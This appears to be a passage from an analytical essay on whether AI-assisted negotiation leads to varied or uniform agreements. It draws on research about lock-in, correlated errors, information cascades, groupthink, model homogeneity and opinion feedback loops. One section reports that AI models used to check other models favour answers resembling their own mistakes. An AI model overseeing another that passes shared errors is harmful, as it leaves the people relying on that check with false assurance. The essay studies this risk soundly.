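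MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is about 5 to 10 per cent of the best possible, leaving aside the danger of suffering on a vast scale. His earlier guess was below 1 per cent. The possibility of trade is a large part of why he raised it.

A reader of the summary added a useful argument against concentrated power, and MacAskill agreed. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of the world's power can get 10 per cent of what it wants through trade. If a lottery weighted by power instead gave one group control of everything, this group would have a 1 per cent chance of getting all it wanted, which is worth a tenth as much on average. So when nobody knows which group is right, it is safer to leave many groups with some power than to let one view take over.

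### Society as a patchwork

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think much depends on finding the right moral view. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, reject the search for one. They think much writing on AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

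Leibo and his co-authors instead borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt. Communities with different values are the patches, and courts, legislatures, customs and negotiation stitch them together. Someone who loses in court can think the ruling is wrong and still obey it because she accepts the procedure. Leibo and his co-authors want AI to fit into this arrangement, with communities shaping the systems they use and authority divided among many overlapping bodies.

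Their main evidence is that many disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. This is strong evidence about real negotiators but much weaker evidence about ideal ones, whom nobody has observed. They also refuse to assume that communities will come to agree on factual questions, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. That goes too far for the fishing case, where the stock will shrink whatever each community accepts as evidence. The paper is also not independent support for Krier's essay, since he is one of its authors.

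Leibo and colleagues also describe two obstacles to worldwide action. Joint efforts often fail to start because each party waits for the others, and those that do start attract free riders, who benefit without contributing. These obstacles help keep the world a patchwork, and AI might reduce them. For example, software could draft a contract that binds nobody until 100 states have signed, and then monitor who keeps to it. Some of today's variety may therefore disappear as coordination gets easier, even if people's values remain just as different.

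### What pulls towards a single standard

Some choices are worth more when other people make them too. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, whether or not it is better.

His model can be applied to states choosing between two formats for the contracts their AI negotiators write. Format A suits half the states better, and format B suits the other half. The states choose one at a time, in random order. Each state gets 10 points for picking the format that suits it better or 5 for picking the other, plus 2 points for every state already using the format it picks.

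Suppose the first three states all happen to prefer A. The fourth prefers B, which would give it 10 points, but A now gives it 5 + 6 = 11, so it chooses A, as does every later state. In this example, whichever format first gets three states ahead always wins, and on average this takes only nine states. B was just as likely to win at the start. A subsidy of 2 points for B would have led the fourth state to choose B. Once 99 states use A, the same subsidy would not change the hundredth state's choice, because that state gets at least 203 points from A and only 10 from B without the subsidy.

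AI could weaken this effect. If it translates between the formats so well that each matching state adds only 0.1 points, a format needs a lead of 51 states to win over everybody, which would take about 2,600 states on average. There are fewer than 200, so both formats would almost certainly survive. The effect of easier coordination on variety therefore depends partly on whether AI makes it easier to translate between formats, which helps states stay different, or to join a common one, which makes them more alike.

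Competing options can also coexist when additional users stop making an option more attractive, or when users' circumstances differ enough. Arthur mentions two kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market until the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton. But Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in worse. If an AI mediator credibly predicts that format A will win, governments may choose A before any state has adopted it.

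Krier could reply that the people in Arthur's model cannot bargain. Arthur notes that they have no market in which to pay one another to explore a less developed option. Cheaper bargaining could supply that market, or let everyone switch together. But many of the people who would benefit from the exploration arrive later, so they cannot help pay for it.

The size of an agreement also depends on how far the harm spreads, because a bargain has to include everyone affected. That may be one street for diesel fumes, but it is the whole world for carbon dioxide. Krier makes an exception for catastrophes. He wants the state to forbid acts such as releasing a deadly pathogen, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to do that. The same reasoning applies between states, since a country with strict controls is still exposed to a pathogen that escapes from a country with lax ones. A common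 minimum standard is worth having for dangers like this, and the concern is whether the standard is right.

Large coalitions can also spread rules that could have stayed local. The ozone treaty restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The European Union can ban fish imports from countries that fail to act against illegal fishing, as it did to Belize, Cambodia and Guinea in 2014. The Forethought essay mentions British pressure on other countries to abolish slavery. Such penalties work like the matching points in Arthur's model, because countries that stay out lose more with each new member. Even fish that never leave one lake could come under a worldwide rule if the countries that buy them insist on it.

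Cheap monitoring would make penalties easier to apply. But AI might also help those under pressure to organize, as in Krier's example of 10,000 residents whose agents form a bargaining group against a factory almost instantly. Small countries could combine in the same way against a large market, though they would still have to do without its customers while they held out. Outside pressure helped to end slavery and protect the ozone layer, but it would work just as well for a mistaken rule.

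### Agents that choose alike

Even when the parties gain nothing from having matching agreements, separate deals may turn out similar because similar AI systems negotiate them. Krier expects future agents to have varied uses, but says many may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors".

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues measured how often AI models make the same choice. They gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group could give any valid answer. The researchers told a second group to expect a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third to expect one for giving a different answer. Partners could not communicate. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told about a reward.

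| Share of pairs giving the same answer | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models were much better than people at matching each other's answers and worse at giving different ones. They picked the number 1 about 6 per cent of the time when any number would do, but 79 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching. When they were rewarded for differing, their written reasoning often referred to choosing something obscure, yet copies of the same model still gave the same answer in more than a quarter of pairs.

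The models could have differed more often. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, agreement fell to 12 per cent between copies of the same model and 3 per cent between different models. Giving the models the personal details of real participants made them behave more like people, but they were still less successful than people at choosing different answers.

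The 16 models are now at least a year old, and their results varied widely. When models were rewarded for giving different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 per cent of the time and copies of Gemma3-27B 93 per cent. Naming a colour is also very different from negotiating a treaty, and negotiators who can talk can arrange to make different choices. Ballestero and colleagues cite a study of bargaining by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found no evidence that deals made through AI were more alike than deals between people. Buyers and sellers want opposite things, as do the two sides in Krier's example of the lorry and the residents, so that study is more relevant to his argument and supports it.

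The column for cases where any answer will do is the most relevant to the fishing nations. If 100 coasts negotiate separately, everyone could learn from their different rules, but no coast gains by being different. Each may well accept the minimum size its AI suggests. Differences in fish, boats and markets would produce some variety, since a good agent would take them into account. But where the evidence leaves several sizes equally reasonable, agents built on the same model could all suggest the same one. Somebody would have to pay for or require deliberate variety in the rules.

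### When the deals stay different

Easier coordination should produce a variety of agreements when a deal affects only those who make it, being different has few disadvantages, and outsiders can refuse without punishment. But it can lead to a single global rule if harm crosses every border, if each new member makes joining more attractive, or if a large coalition can penalise those who stay out. Nobody has tested these conditions together, so applying them to particular cases requires judgement.

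| Subject | What decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries on residential streets | The fumes stay local | Many deals under one national framework |
| Fish from one lake, eaten nearby | No outsider is affected | Many rules, perhaps similar if the same AI proposes them |
| The same fish, sold abroad | Importers can refuse the catch | One rule, set by the largest buyers |
| Contract formats for AI negotiators | How well AI translates between them | Several formats if translation is good, one if it is poor |
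| Controls on dangerous pathogens | One lax country endangers the rest | One minimum standard, if states can agree at all |
| Whether fish suffering counts | Whether dissenters can trade without penalty | Lasting disagreement, unless pressure or copying ends it |

The two rows about the lake show how easily variety can disappear. The fish, the boats and the people living there are the same in both, and the only difference is that in one, somebody far away has started buying the catch.

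## Why agreement within a human group can conceal error

Suppose the large buyers get their way and 190 governments endorse one minimum size for fish. How strongly their agreement supports the rule depends on how many of their ministries worked out the answer for themselves. The agreement can look like strong evidence even if few did, because so many ministries, each with its own biologists, seem unlikely to all make the same mistake.

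### How many judgements a crowd contains

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each judge picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 75 per cent of the time with 11 judges and about 98 per cent of the time with 101. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to get the answer wrong.

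Now suppose that 100 of the 101 judges copy the remaining one. The vote is unanimous, yet it is right only 60 per cent of the time. An outsider would probably trust it more than a vote of 61 to 40. But if the judges in the split vote were independent, and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the majority being right.

Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the effective number of judgements, which is the number of fully independent judgements that would carry as much information. If *n* people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth

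*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Averaging people's estimates cancels the mistakes they make separately, but not the mistakes they share, perhaps because they all read the same survey. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.2, the average of 100 people's estimates is less accurate than the average of five independent estimates, and adding more people would never make it more accurate than that.

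People's answers do not reveal that their errors are correlated. Imagine that 100 biologists estimate the length at which a fish first spawns, and that each is typically wrong by 10 centimetres. Their average is typically wrong by 1 centimetre if their errors are independent, but by about 4.6 centimetres if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. In the second case, a statistician who assumed independence and looked at the spread of the 100 answers would report a typical error of only 0.9 centimetres.

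Condorcet's conclusion needs a similar correction. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that voters are "notoriously" not independent, and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose, for example, that all the judges have read the same survey, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time. When it does, each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and when it misleads them, only a 20 per cent chance. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority verdict of 101 judges is right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if they were independent, and adding more judges doesn't help. In this example, the wrong verdicts have larger majorities (about 81 to 20) than the right ones (about 71 to 30).

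Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, trace the difficulty to a tension between independence and competence. Given that the survey is misleading, the judges in this example vote independently, but each is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over good and bad surveys, the judges are competent, but their votes are no longer independent. Ignoring the survey would make their votes more independent but leave them less informed.

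### Sensible people who copy

People can copy one another even if each reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes sequences in which each person does best to follow earlier choices and ignore their own information. Later choices in such a cascade add no evidence.

The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010) quotes a classroom example. An urn is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue, or two blue and one red. Students take turns drawing a marble, putting it back without showing it to anyone, and announcing which colour they think is in the majority. Suppose the urn is mostly red, but the first two students draw blue.

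1. The first student guesses blue, so the others can infer that she drew blue.
2. The second student also guesses blue. If he had drawn red, the evidence would have been tied, and we can assume he would have gone with his own marble. So the others can infer that he drew blue too.
3. The third student draws red. She knows of two blue marbles and one red, which makes a mostly blue urn twice as likely as a mostly red one, so she guesses blue. She would have said the same if she had drawn blue, so her guess tells the others nothing.
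4. The fourth student knows no more than the third did and also guesses blue, as does everyone after him.

If everyone reasons this way, a long line of students settles on the wrong colour one time in five. If 101 students instead showed one another their marbles, they would identify the urn more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the experiment with groups of six and paid people for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. But people may not have been reasoning as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than the reasoning in the theory did. Following that rule helps the group, because a person who guesses based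 on their own marble gives everyone else some evidence.

Cascades are also fragile. Even after a hundred guesses of blue, a student who openly shows one red marble can end the cascade, because everybody knows the hundred guesses were based on only two draws. The students could avoid a cascade by announcing how sure they are. The third student would be 67 per cent sure of blue after drawing red and 89 per cent sure after drawing blue, so her answer would reveal which marble she drew. This helps explain why *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) concludes that learning from others can pool information efficiently or block learning completely.

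A government that can see which countries have signed a treaty, but not the studies behind their decisions, is in the same position as the third student. Fast negotiations could put more governments in this position, because a month is long enough to learn what neighbouring countries have decided but far too short to survey a fish stock. Publishing each country's evidence would help a great deal.

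### When people see one another's estimates

Groups that exchange numerical estimates might do better than groups that exchange guesses of red or blue, because an estimate conveys more information. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198), and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw the other students' estimates or the average on some questions, and nothing on others.

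When students saw what others thought, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true answer tended to end up near its edge or outside it, instead of near the middle. The students nevertheless became more confident.

However, individual students did improve on average. A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. So if the variance shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen. Farrell (2011) confirmed this by reanalysing the Zurich data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. In their reply, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) warned of "a collective tunnel vision".

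Sharing estimates can make each member of a group more accurate while hiding how uncertain the group's answer is. Suppose the right minimum size for a fish is 46 centimetres, and three advisers suggest 30, 44 and 52. They hear that the average is 42, and all three adopt it. Their average squared error falls from 99 to 16, while the squared error of the group's average stays at 16. But the minister they advise now hears 42 three times and has no reason to consider 46, whereas the original range of answers would have shown the need for caution.

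In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and put most of the participants into networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In the centralised networks, one person saw the average estimate of all the others, who saw only that person's estimate. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

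After two revisions, the average estimate was more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks, and its error had fallen by about 10 per cent overall. Individual error fell by 23 per cent. The control groups' averages did not improve. The decentralised groups improved because people who started close to the truth tended to change their answers less, so the others moved towards them.

In the centralised networks, the group followed whoever happened to be in the middle. The error of the average fell by 43 per cent when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. An AI mediator that talks to every party and makes its own suggestions would be in a similar position.

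The type of network can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because they were decentralised too, with every student seeing information about the whole group. Becker (2018), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Lorenz and colleagues did observe a slight fall in error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) also reports that the more accurate students in Zurich had changed their answers less, as in the later experiment. The most likely explanation is that sharing estimates helped a little in both experiments, but only the later one was large enough to detect the improvement.

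But agreement was a poor guide to accuracy even in the groups that improved. In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent while the error of the average fell by only 10 per cent, so the groups looked far more accurate than they were. The average was typically about 0.7 standard deviations from the truth at the start and about 1.1 at the end, because the standard deviation had shrunk more than the error.

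Giving everyone equal influence is not always best either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the best way to distribute influence depends on the group's first guesses. A few absurdly high guesses distort an average that counts everyone equally, so the group may do better to follow one member, who probably didn't make one of those guesses. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats centralisation as the key property of a network for estimates like these, though other properties matter when groups search for solutions to problems.

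The value of discussion also depends on whether people then decide separately or together. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) examined 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. Estimates moved closer together in 90 per cent of them. People who revised their estimates were more likely to become more accurate than less, often even when their group's average got worse, and the most accurate quarter benefited too. Discussion is therefore likely to help coastal authorities that each set their own rule afterwards. If they all adopt one rule, its quality depends on the accuracy of the group, which discussion improves much less reliably.

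Governments also have to decide whether to sign, which is a yes-or-no question. According to Becker's thesis, groups may not correct their answers to such questions as they do numerical estimates, because the more confident people tend to be right only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, discussion may make the error more common.

### Groupthink and its tests

Unlike people in the estimation experiments, delegates in a conference room can see one another and often have something to gain by conforming. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, although they almost never made mistakes when alone. They conformed far less often when one actor gave the right answer. As Becker recounts, Morton Deutsch and Harold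 Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955 and found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously.

The psychologist Irving Janis attributed several American foreign policy disasters to a subtler pressure, the desire of a cohesive group to agree. He called the resulting suppression of doubt groupthink. His book *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) describes how President Kennedy's advisers approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 after several of them had kept their doubts to themselves. Janis thought groupthink arose when a close-knit group was cut off from outside advice, had a leader who pushed a favoured plan, lacked a methodical way to compare options, and was under stress with little hope of finding anything better. Members would then censor themselves, believe they were unanimous and stop looking for alternatives.

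One of Janis's own comparisons fits this theory poorly. Many of the same advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis 18 months later, which he counted as a success. They were still a close group under great stress, but the procedure had changed. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, had the advisers work in smaller groups, and asked two of them to challenge every proposal.

Later tests had similar results. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues used a standard set of descriptions to rate historians' accounts of the same kinds of decisions. They mostly agreed with Janis about which groups had shown groupthink, but found that faulty organisation and procedures predicted groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. In an experiment Carrie Leana published in 1985, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than those in other groups, perhaps because it is easier to disagree with friends.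 James Esser, who reviewed 25 years of research in 1998, found little experimental evidence that cohesion causes groupthink, and better evidence that leaders do harm when they push their own view. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reviewed the research in the same year and found that researchers had rarely observed the full set of symptoms together.

The central part of Janis's theory has therefore failed. Cohesion does not reliably lead to bad decisions, stress has not held up well as a cause, and the symptoms do not form a single syndrome. The idea that a leader can narrow the discussion by stating a preference early has held up better. The experiments have weaknesses too, since most used students who had only just met and lacked the loyalties of a cabinet. Still, the results suggest worrying less about whether negotiators like one another and more about who writes the first draft. An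 AI mediator that offers a complete treaty at the start of talks could narrow the discussion in much the same way as a leader who states a preference early.

### Real and assigned dissent

Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested how well this works. Groups discussed a personal injury case, and one member disagreed, either sincerely or because the experimenters had assigned that role. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate really held the view he had been told to argue.

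In a related study from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. Listeners have more reason to engage with a sincere dissenter, who takes a risk by speaking up and might be persuaded, than with someone playing a part, who will go on objecting whatever anyone says.

These studies measured the ideas people came up with, and more ideas do not guarantee a correct decision. Assigned critics are also better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Governments could now have an AI write the case against every draft treaty at almost no cost, and they probably should. But everyone would know that the AI had been told to object, so they may take its objections less seriously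 than those of a fishing nation that expects to lose half its catch.

### From committees to states

Condorcet's theorem and the formula for correlated errors are mathematical, so they apply to governments as well as to students. If the correlation between governments' errors were 0.2, the 190 that endorsed the fishing rule would be equivalent to 4.9 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown and surely varies from subject to subject.

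States can share an error. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, intelligence services in several countries, including some whose governments opposed the war, believed that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons. The services had exchanged reports, so their judgments were not fully independent. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one informant, code-named Curveball, who made up the story he told German intelligence. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed groupthink, but the shared source is a simpler explanation for why the laboratory claim appeared in more than one country.

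When many governments adopt the same policy, it is often hard to tell why. In a 2007 review of the research, Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett described four explanations. Governments may copy what prestigious countries and experts favour, give in to pressure from powerful states, compete for trade and investment, or learn from results elsewhere. Widespread adoption is good evidence for a policy only if governments are learning from results, and many of the studies could not separate learning from the other three explanations.

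States also have some protection that committees lack. Their interests conflict, their delegates answer to different governments, and rivals have reason to look for flaws in each other's proposals. This protection is weaker on technical subjects, where a few specialists who trained at the same universities may advise most delegations.

Results from one culture may not hold in another. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith compared 133 experiments like Asch's from 17 countries and found that people conformed more in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual. Conformity in the United States had also fallen since the 1950s. The estimation experiments all used questions with known answers, and Lorenz and colleagues expect people to follow one another even more when a question has no agreed answer, as with most questions about values.

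Cultures can also make the same moral mistake without copying one another. Ancient Greece and Rome, China and the Aztec empire all practised slavery, although the Aztecs had no contact with the others. Owners everywhere benefited from slavery, and they had far more say than slaves over what their society accepted. A survey of the world's rulers in 1500 would have found broad agreement that slavery was acceptable, much of it reached independently, but left out almost everyone with a strong reason to object.

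## What happens when people rely on the same AI models

If the 190 fisheries ministries all asked the same AI model what minimum size to set, they could make the same error without copying one another. Each would have its own staff, conversation with the AI and report, so the results would look to an outsider like 190 separate studies.

The AI could still make every ministry more accurate, for example if each ministry averages its own estimate with the AI's and the AI's mistake is unrelated to the ministries' mistakes.

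| | AI's typical error | One ministry's typical error | Typical error of the average of all 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries' errors unrelated, no AI | – | 10 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Ministries' errors unrelated, with AI | 10 cm | 7.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Ministries' errors correlated at 0.2, no AI | – | 10 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Ministries' errors correlated at 0.2, with AI | 5 cm | 5.6 cm | 3.4 cm |

If the ministries' errors are unrelated, each ministry has a good reason to use the AI, but when they all do, the average of their estimates becomes about seven times less accurate. This is because the AI's mistake is in every estimate and doesn't cancel out in the average as the ministries' own mistakes mostly do. If the ministries already share some errors and the AI is better than they are, its advice improves the average too. It also raises the correlation between any two ministries' errors from 0.2 to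 0.36, so an outsider should treat their agreement as weaker evidence, even though the figure they agree on is more accurate.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

The ministries could each choose a different model, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. They will probably often make the same ones, because a few companies make most of the leading models, train them on much of the same public text, and tune them in similar ways to give answers that people rate highly. Some companies also train their models on text generated by other models.

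In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
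| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

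Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people taking the same test would often choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and they did not compare the models with human test-takers.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and treated human ratings as correct. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of judgements, 20 such models are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error shared by all 20 models.

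Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the problem grows as models improve. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, since good models agree whenever they are both right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

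Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 49 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer another 3 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 52 per cent. If they give the same answer 76 per cent of the time, κ is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

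Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that tuning plays a part, though the comparison cannot prove it. Both papers tested models that are now well over a year old, so the figures for today's models may differ.

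A cautious ministry might ask a second AI to check the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). Kim and colleagues found the same weakness. Because an AI marker tends to pass wrong answers it would have given itself, it may miss the shared mistakes that the ministry most needs it to catch.

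Checking by hand would catch more, but one ministry would pay for work that benefits every government under the rule. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem in theory. Each user gains by leaving more to the AI, but this lowers standards of evidence for everybody unless users communicate or institutions set rules.

### Questions with many good answers

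Many decisions in drafting a treaty, such as what the preamble should emphasise or which options to consider, have no single right answer, whereas a minimum fish size can be right or wrong. If every delegation's AI suggests the same three options, the delegates may never think of a fourth.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real open-ended requests to chatbots. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used software to score the similarity of the answers, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models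 used some identical phrases.

One experiment in the same paper points to a possible cause. Developers often use a second AI, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer and found that reward models matched human opinion less well when people thought two answers were about equally good. If training keeps rewarding one of several equally good answers, the others will become rare.

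Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers from 25 models formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test on 15 newer models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original ones. They found one dominant idea, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the newer models' answers and 90.2 per cent of the older models' answers, while weaving made up 3.3 per cent of the older set. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics they tried.

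Their more damaging criticism concerns how the similarity scores are interpreted. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these score about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But two answers to the same request share a topic and style even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

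Neither paper measured how much people's answers to these requests vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, which did include people, two different models matched on simple open-ended choices more than twice as often as two people did. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The models' lack of variety therefore seems real, though the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* exaggerate it.

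### Mistaking an echo for evidence

Users also influence the AI, because developers train new models on what users write and prefer. An opinion can therefore travel from users to the AI and back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model of this loop to examine when it would entrench a false belief.

In the model, *N* − 1 users and one AI all estimate the same number, such as the length at which a fish first spawns. In every round, each takes a new measurement with random error. The users never talk to one another. They tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports back. The AI gives each user's belief a trust weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a trust weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth.

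The users' mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source. Here is what happens to their confidence:

1. The AI adds its own evidence to λ₁ times the combined confidence of all *N* − 1 users.
2. Each user adds their own evidence to λ₂ times the AI's confidence.
3. Each user therefore gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the average user's earlier confidence, and counts it as new evidence.

If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1, the echo weakens on each trip and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, so new measurements soon make almost no difference. With 100 users, the echo grows once both weights exceed 0.1. If both are 0.12, each trip multiplies the echo by 1.44, making it 38 times as strong after ten trips. If both are 0.08, each trip multiplies it by 0.64, leaving about 1 per cent after ten trips.

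Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, each user's combined belief will almost certainly never settle on the true value. Each user's own measurements still average out to the truth, but the user comes to give them almost no weight.

The proof does not establish how wrong the users will be. Suppose a single measurement is typically off by 10 centimetres and the weights are 0.12. By the model's equations, 100 users with unrelated errors would typically lock in an estimate that is wrong by about 4 millimetres, which hardly matters. If a warm spell instead makes everyone's first ten measurements 10 centimetres too high, and every later one is accurate, those ten rounds keep about 84 per cent of the weight and the users' estimate stays 8.4 centimetres too high. Someone who ignored the AI and averaged 1,000 measurements, including those ten, would be wrong by 1 millimetre. The loop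 is therefore most dangerous when people begin with the same mistake and would otherwise have corrected it.

The result also depends on trust staying the same as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that it may not, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. A user who knew that the AI had learned from people like her could discount its advice, which would weaken the loop.

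Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, while another copy played an expert who had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions bunched near one extreme. However, the researchers told the simulated people that the expert was knowledgeable and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance, which probably encouraged them to agree and to take extreme positions. Because every participant was the same model, the group also had little of the variety that a human group would start with.

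### A year of real conversations

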